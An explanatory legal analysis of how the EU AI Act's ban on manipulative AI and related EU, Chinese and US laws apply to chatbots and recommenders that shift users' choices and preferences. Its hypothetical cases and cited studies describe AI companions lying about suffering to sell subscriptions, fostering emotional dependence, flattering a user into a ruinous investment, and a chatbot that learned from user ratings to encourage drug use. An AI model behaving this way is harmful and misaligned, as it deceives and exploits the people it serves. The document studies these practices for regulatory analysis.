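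The distortion must be substantial. In the Commission's view, people make an informed decision when they understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour. The Commission also counts damage to how people form opinions and beliefs as distortion. It borrows from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way.

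Consumer law tests a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, defined as someone reasonably well informed and observant. The Commission uses a similar test based on the average member of the group that an AI system affects. On its own, this test could miss a chatbot that treats most users well but manipulates a vulnerable 2%. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised or harms specific vulnerable groups.

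The ban requires that people would not otherwise have taken the decision, which is a legal version of the counterfactual baseline. Randomised experiments can provide evidence of this. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment showed that some people gave money they would otherwise have kept. The researchers could not identify those people, but an authority that has to show only a likely effect doesn't always need to identify them. However, the result doesn't prove material distortion, because a good argument can also change what people decide.

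### Significant harm

The Act does not define "significant harm" either. The European Commission interprets it to include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and suggests that authorities consider how severe the harm is, whether it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count. Psychological harm may build up over time, so a single conversation need not be harmful on its own.

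The Commission says that the number of people affected matters, but that the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. If a chatbot manipulated a million people into wasting €5 each, the total loss would be €5 million, but no individual would have lost much, so point (a) would probably not apply. The same reasoning would exclude a small shift in the opinions of millions of people.

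The causal link depends partly on what the provider could have foreseen. If a user becomes depressed because of events in his life that the provider could not know about, the Commission would not hold the provider responsible. The Commission would also consider whether the provider had taken precautions, such as telling users how the system works, giving them controls, and following industry standards.

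Some of these precautions may not reduce the harm. AI labels did not measurably weaken persuasion in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues or by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, although the Commission expects visible labels on chatbots and deepfakes to reduce deception and the distortion of people's opinions. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that a system may still distort people's behaviour despite a notice, so a label should not be a complete defence. An authority could ask the company for evidence that its precautions work, not just that it has taken them.

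### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Unlike under point (a), an authority doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, because members of these groups may already be less able to make one.

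The European Commission gives examples for each group:

- Age: an AI toy rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, or a system targets older people with scams.
- Disability: a therapeutic chatbot takes advantage of users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.
- Social or economic situation: an algorithm targets people in poor areas with advertisements for predatory loans.

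The Commission recommends extra caution when these groups are at risk, since a risk acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for a child. It also describes chatbots that simulate emotion to make children attached and keep them talking. Such attachment can make children anxious and dependent, and can hamper their social development. This is one of the few places where the Commission treats gradual changes in someone's values and relationships as part of a serious harm.

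A "specific social or economic situation" can include extreme poverty, heavy debt, temporary unemployment or being a migrant. It does not include loneliness or grief, because anyone can experience them. The Commission notes that a system that exploits lonely people may still fall under point (a), but an authority would have to prove that the system used a prohibited technique and impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.

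### Where the Commission draws the line at persuasion

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion by how openly a system influences people, whose interests it serves, whether those people consent, and whether it complies with other laws. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should give people accurate information and let them evaluate it. The pairs of examples below come from the Commission's guidelines. Systems in the right-hand column are illegal only if they also meet the other conditions, including significant harm.

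| Outside the ban | Manipulative or potentially prohibited |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations with transparent algorithms and user controls | Imperceptible images that steer users towards a choice |
| Emotion analysis that customers know about and that improves their support | Hidden emotion analysis that offers higher prices when someone is likely to buy |
| A companion that keeps users engaged without unhealthy attachment or serious harm | A companion that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour |

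These criteria can conflict. The criterion about interests can't decide a case alone, because an advertisement mainly serves the seller, yet the Act's explanatory text treats ordinary advertising as legitimate in itself. Consent can make some hidden stimuli acceptable, as when people knowingly choose a language course that uses subliminal techniques.

The Commission also describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It places this chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits are greater. The Commission doesn't mention whether the users wanted to quit. Someone who had thought about it and decided to carry on smoking might strongly object to a chatbot that secretly changed what she wanted. Point (a) would give her little protection, because it requires significant harm, not just a change she would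 have rejected.

### Four test cases

The cases below are invented, and the results are predictions based on the Commission's reading, which a court might not follow.

| Condition | Writing assistant with a hidden lean | Recommender that shifts tastes | Companion that pressures a lonely user | Assistant that flatters a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Likely if the company planned and hid the lean | Doubtful | Likely | Arguable |
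| Material distortion | Arguable | Doubtful | Likely | Arguable |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Hard to show | Possible to test with a comparison group | Likely | Hard to show for one person |
| Significant harm | Usually absent | Usually absent | Present if the losses are large | Present if the losses are large |
| Probable result | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Unclear |

Suppose a company secretly instructs its writing assistant to favour standardised testing in schools. Users can read every suggestion, but few notice the bias or its effect on their views. An authority could reasonably call the technique manipulative. If the bias came from the training data instead, and the company didn't know about it, the company could argue that the effect was incidental.

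The experiments led by Williams-Ceci are evidence that such an assistant influences attitudes, but a changed attitude is not yet a decision such as how to vote. The change is also unlikely to count as significant harm to the writer. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, similarly argues that political targeting can affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm. The ban could apply if the assistant led people who were writing about their pensions to put their savings into a fraudulent fund.

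In the second case, a video service recommends more and more celebrity gossip to a woman who used to watch cookery programmes. After a year, she prefers gossip. The service trained its recommender to maximise long-term viewing, which may have rewarded the recommender for changing her tastes. But ordinary ranking is not clearly a manipulative technique, and the Commission counts transparent recommendations with user controls as persuasion rather than manipulation. The woman also knows what she is choosing each time she plays a video.

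Comparing users who saw different recommendations could show how much the recommender had changed people's tastes on average, but not that a liking for gossip is harmful. An authority would have a much stronger case on harm if the recommender had instead drawn a user into compulsive gambling, but the authority would still have to identify a prohibited technique.

A companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it suffers whenever he is away and that only an expensive subscription can keep them together. He spends €6,000 that he needs for rent. The chatbot's claims are false and make him feel guilty, so the technique is likely both deceptive and manipulative. Payment records show when he decided to spend the money, and the conversations show what the chatbot told him first. Losing the rent money is significant financial harm.

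If he had paid €10 a month and been happy with the service, the harm condition would probably not be met, even if the chatbot had told the same lies. Point (b) might cover him if the chatbot exploited his age, a disability or heavy debts, but loneliness alone would not be enough.

The fourth case is the hardest to predict. A woman asks an assistant whether to invest €40,000 in a friend's restaurant. It praises her judgement and leaves out the main risks. She invests and loses all the money. The harm is clear, and she needed to know those risks to make an informed decision.

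The company could say that the flattery was incidental and that it had taken measures to reduce it. An authority could point out that companies have known about this risk at least since OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The woman might also have invested without any encouragement. The authority could estimate how often flattery changes such decisions by randomly assigning volunteers to a flattering or a neutral version and giving both groups the same investment choice.

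### Informed decisions based on changed preferences

Point (a) protects people's ability to make informed decisions, but a system can change what they want without reducing that ability. The casual listener whom YouTube turned into an obsessed fan might spend €800 on concert tickets. She would not have bought them without the recommendations, which meets one part of the legal test. But the recommendations did not make her less able to understand the purchase, since she knows the price, the date and who will be playing.

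The European Commission says in its guidelines, however, that an informed decision includes understanding how an AI system may affect one's behaviour. The fan may not know that the recommendations created her enthusiasm, so she may not be fully informed. In its account of subliminal techniques, the Commission also mentions effects on how people form values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this criterion seems highly subjective and may be difficult to apply.

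Even if a court accepted the argument, the authority would still have to prove significant harm. A person who comes to care less about her friends, and is content with her life, may have suffered none of the harms the Commission lists. If she later becomes seriously depressed from isolation, the authority might establish psychological harm. It would then have to trace the depression back through years of small changes and rule out other causes.

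The speed of the change is less of an obstacle. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can accumulate, and that in cases such as addiction its timing doesn't matter as long as it is reasonably likely. Point (a) could therefore cover a system that uses manipulative techniques to make people gradually addicted. It is much less likely to cover one that gradually changes their tastes, political values or idea of a good relationship without causing such harm.

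### Criticism of the ban

The European Parliament's amendments widened the ban considerably during negotiations. The table compares the Commission's draft, the Parliament's version and the final Act.

| | Draft of 2021 | Parliament's version of June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Same as Parliament's version |
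| Link to distorted behaviour | The system must be designed or used in order to distort it | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm | Significant harm |
| Vulnerabilities in point (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Also personality traits and social or economic situation | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |

These changes addressed several objections. An authority no longer needs to prove that the company wanted to distort people's behaviour. The ban can now cover techniques that people consciously notice, and it includes financial harm. But the harm must be significant, and the final version of point (b) leaves out personality traits. Point (b) therefore does not cover a system that identifies and exploits impulsive or anxious people, unless their vulnerability is also due to one of the listed characteristics.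 The European Commission says that point (a) may cover such cases.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues complained that the Parliament had added new terms without defining them. They suggested that manipulation interferes with how people reason, while deception gives them false information to reason from. The final Act still does not define the terms, but the Commission's guidelines use a similar distinction, which companies and authorities can use until the Court of Justice decides what the terms mean.

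Zhong and colleagues also wanted practical examples based on psychology. They describe a recommender that detects a user's slightly racist views and shows him increasingly extreme posts. He begins to think that most people like him share those views, because he judges what is normal from the examples he sees. The guidelines contain many examples, including a chatbot that pushes migrants towards violent extremism, but they don't explain how to decide when an ordinary recommender has moved someone's views far enough to break the law.

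Zhong and colleagues report that some researchers proposed narrowing the ban by removing subliminal techniques from Article 5, because the evidence for them was so inconsistent. The legislators kept them. If the techniques don't work, banning them does little harm, since companies lose nothing useful by avoiding them. But the ban may direct attention away from influences with better evidence behind them, such as the writing assistants that shifted people's opinions using ordinary, visible text.

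*Strengthening the EU AI Act* objects that a rule about behaviour can miss distorted preferences. The final text only partly meets this objection. An authority can act before harm occurs, but it must still identify a likely distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm. It cannot act solely because a system has given someone a preference they would have rejected.

There are good reasons to keep the ban narrow. The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because breaches carry the highest fines and interfere most with the freedoms of others. In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, García Majado (2025) quotes the Act's principle that rules should match the "intensity and scope" of the risks. A wide ban could also discourage useful services, such as tutoring, that change what people want.

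These reasons justify a high threshold for the heaviest penalties, but influence below the threshold may still be harmful. A milder rule could require companies to measure gradual changes in users' preferences and reduce the ones users reject, without banning every such change.

### Enforcing the ban

The bans took effect six months before the rules on authorities and penalties. According to the European Commission, people could already ask a national court for an injunction against a prohibited practice during that period. Fines became possible on 2 August 2025.

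A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €140 million. The maximum fines for breaking the Act's labelling rules are much lower.

Responsibility is divided as follows:

- Each EU country designates market surveillance authorities, which can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with reason to suspect a breach can complain.
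- If a case affects several countries, the national authority must inform the Commission and the other countries' authorities. The Commission can then decide whether the practice is prohibited, so that countries don't reach different conclusions about the same system.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, which face fines of up to €1.5 million.

In another post in its series, the Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly scattered, since different authorities within one country may be responsible for different prohibitions. About a year after the bans took effect, it reported that no authority had announced any action under them. This doesn't prove that companies are complying, because the first authorities received their powers only in August 2025 and an investigation can take a long time to become public.

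Evidence will be hard to gather. Outsiders can buy a subscription to a companion chatbot and record how it responds when they try to leave. They usually can't see its training objective, the company's internal tests or the conversations of people who were harmed. An authority would need these records to establish whether the chatbot manipulates users regularly, whether the company knew, and whether its precautions worked. For a recommender system, the authority might also need an experiment lasting several months.

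The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, mentions new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Central enforcement could help regulate large chatbot companies, whose products reach users in every member state.

The amendments also added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented and one on child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes providers responsible if their systems are intended to produce such material, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards.

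An authority can check much of this by looking at what a system produces, without estimating what a user would have decided without the system. Legislators could similarly ban specific manipulative behaviour, such as a companion chatbot claiming to suffer when someone cancels a subscription. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than point (a), but training might replace the banned behaviour with something subtler, as it did in the simulated booking conversations.

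## Other laws that limit how AI systems influence users

To apply the Article 5 ban, an authority has to work out what people would have decided without the AI system. Most other laws on AI influence instead require developers to test their models, platforms to offer a feed without profiling, or companion chatbots to interrupt long conversations. An authority can check these measures more easily, but a company can take all of them and still change what its users want.

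### Duties on model developers

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address.

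A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance and says its safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), the code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign.

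As CSET explains, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises conversations with several exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

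This definition covers some influence that Article 5 misses. Distorted beliefs count even if nobody has yet made a harmful decision, and a small effect on each of many people could count too. But "strategic" suggests someone is pursuing an aim, so a company could argue that gradual, unplanned changes fall outside the definition. The code weakens that argument by telling signatories to consider a model's own tendency to manipulate people. It doesn't mention preferences, though, and a developer could measure beliefs and behaviour without checking whether what users want has changed.

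The code also requires test results to be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can show this, for example, by documenting how the test conditions differ from real use. A company that tested only single conversations with paid volunteers might struggle to show this if its customers talk to the chatbot every day. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to a "safe reference model" or the company can't find suitable evaluators. A model released before the code can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If an old chatbot gradually changed its users and nobody measured the change, a similar successor could therefore avoid independent testing.

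The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) complains that the code's wording on manipulation is too abstract to act on and should name specific threats to elections. Signatories have been trying to make it more concrete. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting about realistic test scenarios involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI-generated content. At the next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed using information about how people use released models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information would especially help detect slow changes, which pre-release tests are too short to catch.

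The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Mondaq reports that one set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. It also oversees AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, so it could compare a developer's manipulation tests with how the finished chatbot behaves with users.

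### Rules on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 25 forbids online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. An authority doesn't have to prove intent or harm. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a recommender option that isn't based on profiling. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

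Authorities and courts have already used these rules. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that appeared to show X had verified an account. Two months earlier, in preliminary proceedings, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and to keep that setting. The apps had been switching people back to the profiled feed.

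An inspector can easily check whether this option exists, but it protects only people who choose it, and a feed without profiling can still promote whatever is most popular. The Act's duty to assess systemic risks goes further because it covers a service's effects on mental well-being and public debate. The Commission relied on this duty in February 2026 when it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive. Its concern was compulsive use, so a recommender that changed people's tastes without making them watch more would be harder to challenge.

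### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

A private conversation with a chatbot may not count as using an online platform, but consumer law applies to any business that deals with consumers. The main EU consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. As Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* explains, the directive generally bans unfair practices, has rules against misleading and aggressive ones, and lists practices that are always illegal. The general ban applies if a practice falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic decisions. Nobody has to prove that the company intended the distortion or that the practice caused significant harm.

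If a companion chatbot lies to sell a lonely man a €10 subscription, the loss is probably too small for Article 5, but an authority could treat the lie as misleading or aggressive under the directive. The authority could gather evidence by opening an account and trying to cancel. The directive would be much less useful against a writing assistant that changes someone's opinion of school exams, because that opinion is unrelated to any purchase.

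On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal says that continuing to use a service counts as an economic decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out. An authority could therefore challenge a design that manipulates people into watching for another hour, even if they pay nothing. Three of the proposed rules are especially relevant to AI:

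- Article 10 bans manipulative interfaces. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it resembles the platform rule but applies to every business with an online interface, and the Commission could add to a list of banned designs.
- Article 17 lets adults switch off features that encourage excessive use. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds: autoplay and other uninterrupted content, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for frequent or timed use, and features that simulate personal relationships.
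- Article 26 covers AI agents that make purchases. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that if an agent's provider earns a commission on a suggested purchase, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer has let it buy without asking.

*The Digital Fairness Act*, in National Law Review, interprets the new digital rules as allowing an authority to punish a breach without showing that the breach was likely to distort anyone's decision, which would remove the hardest thing to prove. William Fry adds that courts and authorities could order companies to disclose how an online practice works, and that the authorities responsible for the AI Act would enforce Article 17 against AI providers. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases that the Commission investigates.

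Critics object that Article 17 leaves addictive features on until the user turns them off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, who calls this a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want such features to stay off until users agree to them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) likewise argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users, though she welcomes its new prohibitions. An opt-out suits people who enjoy autoplay, but someone whose habits have already changed may no longer want to switch it off. A default of "off" would therefore protect more people, with little inconvenience to those who want the feature.

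The proposal leaves stricter rules for minors to the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. Article 14 of the Act, as described in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also bar these chatbots by default from using what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety.

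This comes closer to regulating slow preference change than the other EU rules do. Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. No single message seems harmful, but over months the child may come to prefer the chatbot to other people. Providers would have to predict when ordinary attachment will turn into dependence. Roeingh also notes that the article doesn't directly address the training that makes chatbots agreeable. The memory rule is much easier to test, because an inspector can tell a chatbot something and ask about it the next day.

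Both proposals still need approval from the Parliament and the member states. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) confirms that the Digital Fairness Act was at this stage on 4 December, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

### Rules on chatbots that act like people

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft covers services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. The final wording may differ, but the draft's main requirements are:

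- Providers may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a design goal.
- They must assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene if they find extreme emotions or addiction.
- They must remind people that they are talking to AI when signs of dependence appear, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.
- They must make emotional companions easy to leave, and get a guardian's consent before offering them to minors.

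The draft treats dependence as a problem even when it doesn't lead to a harmful purchase or decision. But a company can detect dependence only by monitoring people's emotions, often in their most private conversations. The draft also tells providers to use training data that reflects "core socialist values", so the regulator would promote the state's influence on users while limiting that of companies.

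In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that the companion isn't human at the start of a conversation (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The law protects users of any age, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

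California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

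Neither state limits emotional dependence directly. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using them, but legislators removed this provision before passing the bill. The remaining rules are easier to check and less likely to affect preferences. AI labels had no detectable effect on persuasion when people already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and a reminder every three hours only repeats this information. A suggestion to take a break could instead work by shortening conversations, but many daily users would never talk long enough to see one.

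### The Texas intent test

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies from developing or deploying AI systems in the state in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and the company first has 60 days to correct the problem. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending on whether the violation could have been corrected.

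An earlier Texas bill copied much of Article 5, including its reference to techniques with the "objective or the effect" of distorting behaviour, but the final law requires intent. This difference would affect a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which learned to encourage drug use because vulnerable users rewarded it. The EU could ban such a system for its effects if significant harm was likely and the other conditions were met. In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that the company intended this behaviour, which is difficult when it emerged from training on user ratings.

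Texas law is broader in one respect, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. But it doesn't cover a recommender system that changes people's tastes, or an AI companion that makes them care less about their friends, even if the company planned the change.

Requiring intent protects developers from penalties for behaviour they couldn't have foreseen. It could also discourage them from looking for problems, since a company that finds a harmful pattern and does nothing creates evidence against itself. Texas reduces this risk by giving companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and performance measures. This information may show that a company rewarded engagement, but it will rarely show that the company wanted users to hurt themselves.

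### What authorities must prove

The table compares what the rules require. "Neither" means an authority doesn't have to prove intent or actual harm, though it must still prove the breach.

| Rule | Intent or harm? | Does it reach slow preference change? | Can a regulator observe a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Neither | Possibly, if it distorts many people's beliefs or behaviour | Yes, with the developer's tests and records |
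| Digital Services Act, manipulative design | Neither | Rarely | Often, by using the platform |
| Digital Services Act, feed without profiling | Neither | Only by giving users a way to avoid profiling | Yes |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Neither | Only through economic decisions | Often, by posing as a customer |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Neither | Only if users switch features off | Yes |
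| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Neither, but dependence must be likely | Yes, for minors' emotional dependence | Memory: yes. Dependence: only with long-term data |
| China's measures (December 2025 draft) | Intent for the rule on design goals, otherwise neither | Yes, for dependence | Reminders: yes. Design goals: only with internal records |
| California SB 243 | Neither, but people who sue must show an injury | No | Mostly, by using the chatbot |
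| New York's companion law | Neither | No | Yes |
| Texas's AI law | Intent | Only towards self-harm, violence or crime | Rarely without internal records |

The rules that are easiest to check mostly regulate a notice or a setting. The rules on dependence are more closely related to preference change, but an authority would need to follow users for months, ideally with a comparison group, to know whether a product had made them dependent.

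### Free-speech objections in the United States

The First Amendment makes it hard for US governments to restrict speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court found that California's studies showed a correlation between the games and aggression in children, but did not show that the games caused it. A law against chatbots that change people's preferences could face the same objection, because few experiments have measured long-term effects. Courts might strike down such a law even with better evidence, since political campaigns, novels and sermons also try to change what people want.

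In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts according to its own standards. But the Court left open whether this applies to recommendation algorithms that respond only to how users behave online.

Defenders of these laws reply that the laws regulate product design, not ideas. A rule against autoplay applies to every video, whatever its message. This argument has had some success. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, although it blocked a provision on hiding the number of likes. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties settled before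 a higher court ruled on the case.

Required notices raise a different objection, because they make companies say something. Courts are more willing to accept notices that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" fits that description well, but a suggestion to take a break is advice, so that part of California's law may be more open to challenge. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Commerce to identify state AI laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment, but the order doesn't repeal any state law.

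Texas's intent requirement makes its ban easier to defend, and the Act includes a clause against interpreting it as restricting free speech. But the ban may still cover protected speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The Texas rule also covers "encouraging" crime, even if the crime is neither imminent nor likely.

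States have more freedom to act against false or misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. A state could punish a company whose companion chatbot makes false claims to sell a subscription, with little risk of losing on free-speech grounds. The state would have a much weaker case if the chatbot persuaded someone to want a different life without deceiving them.
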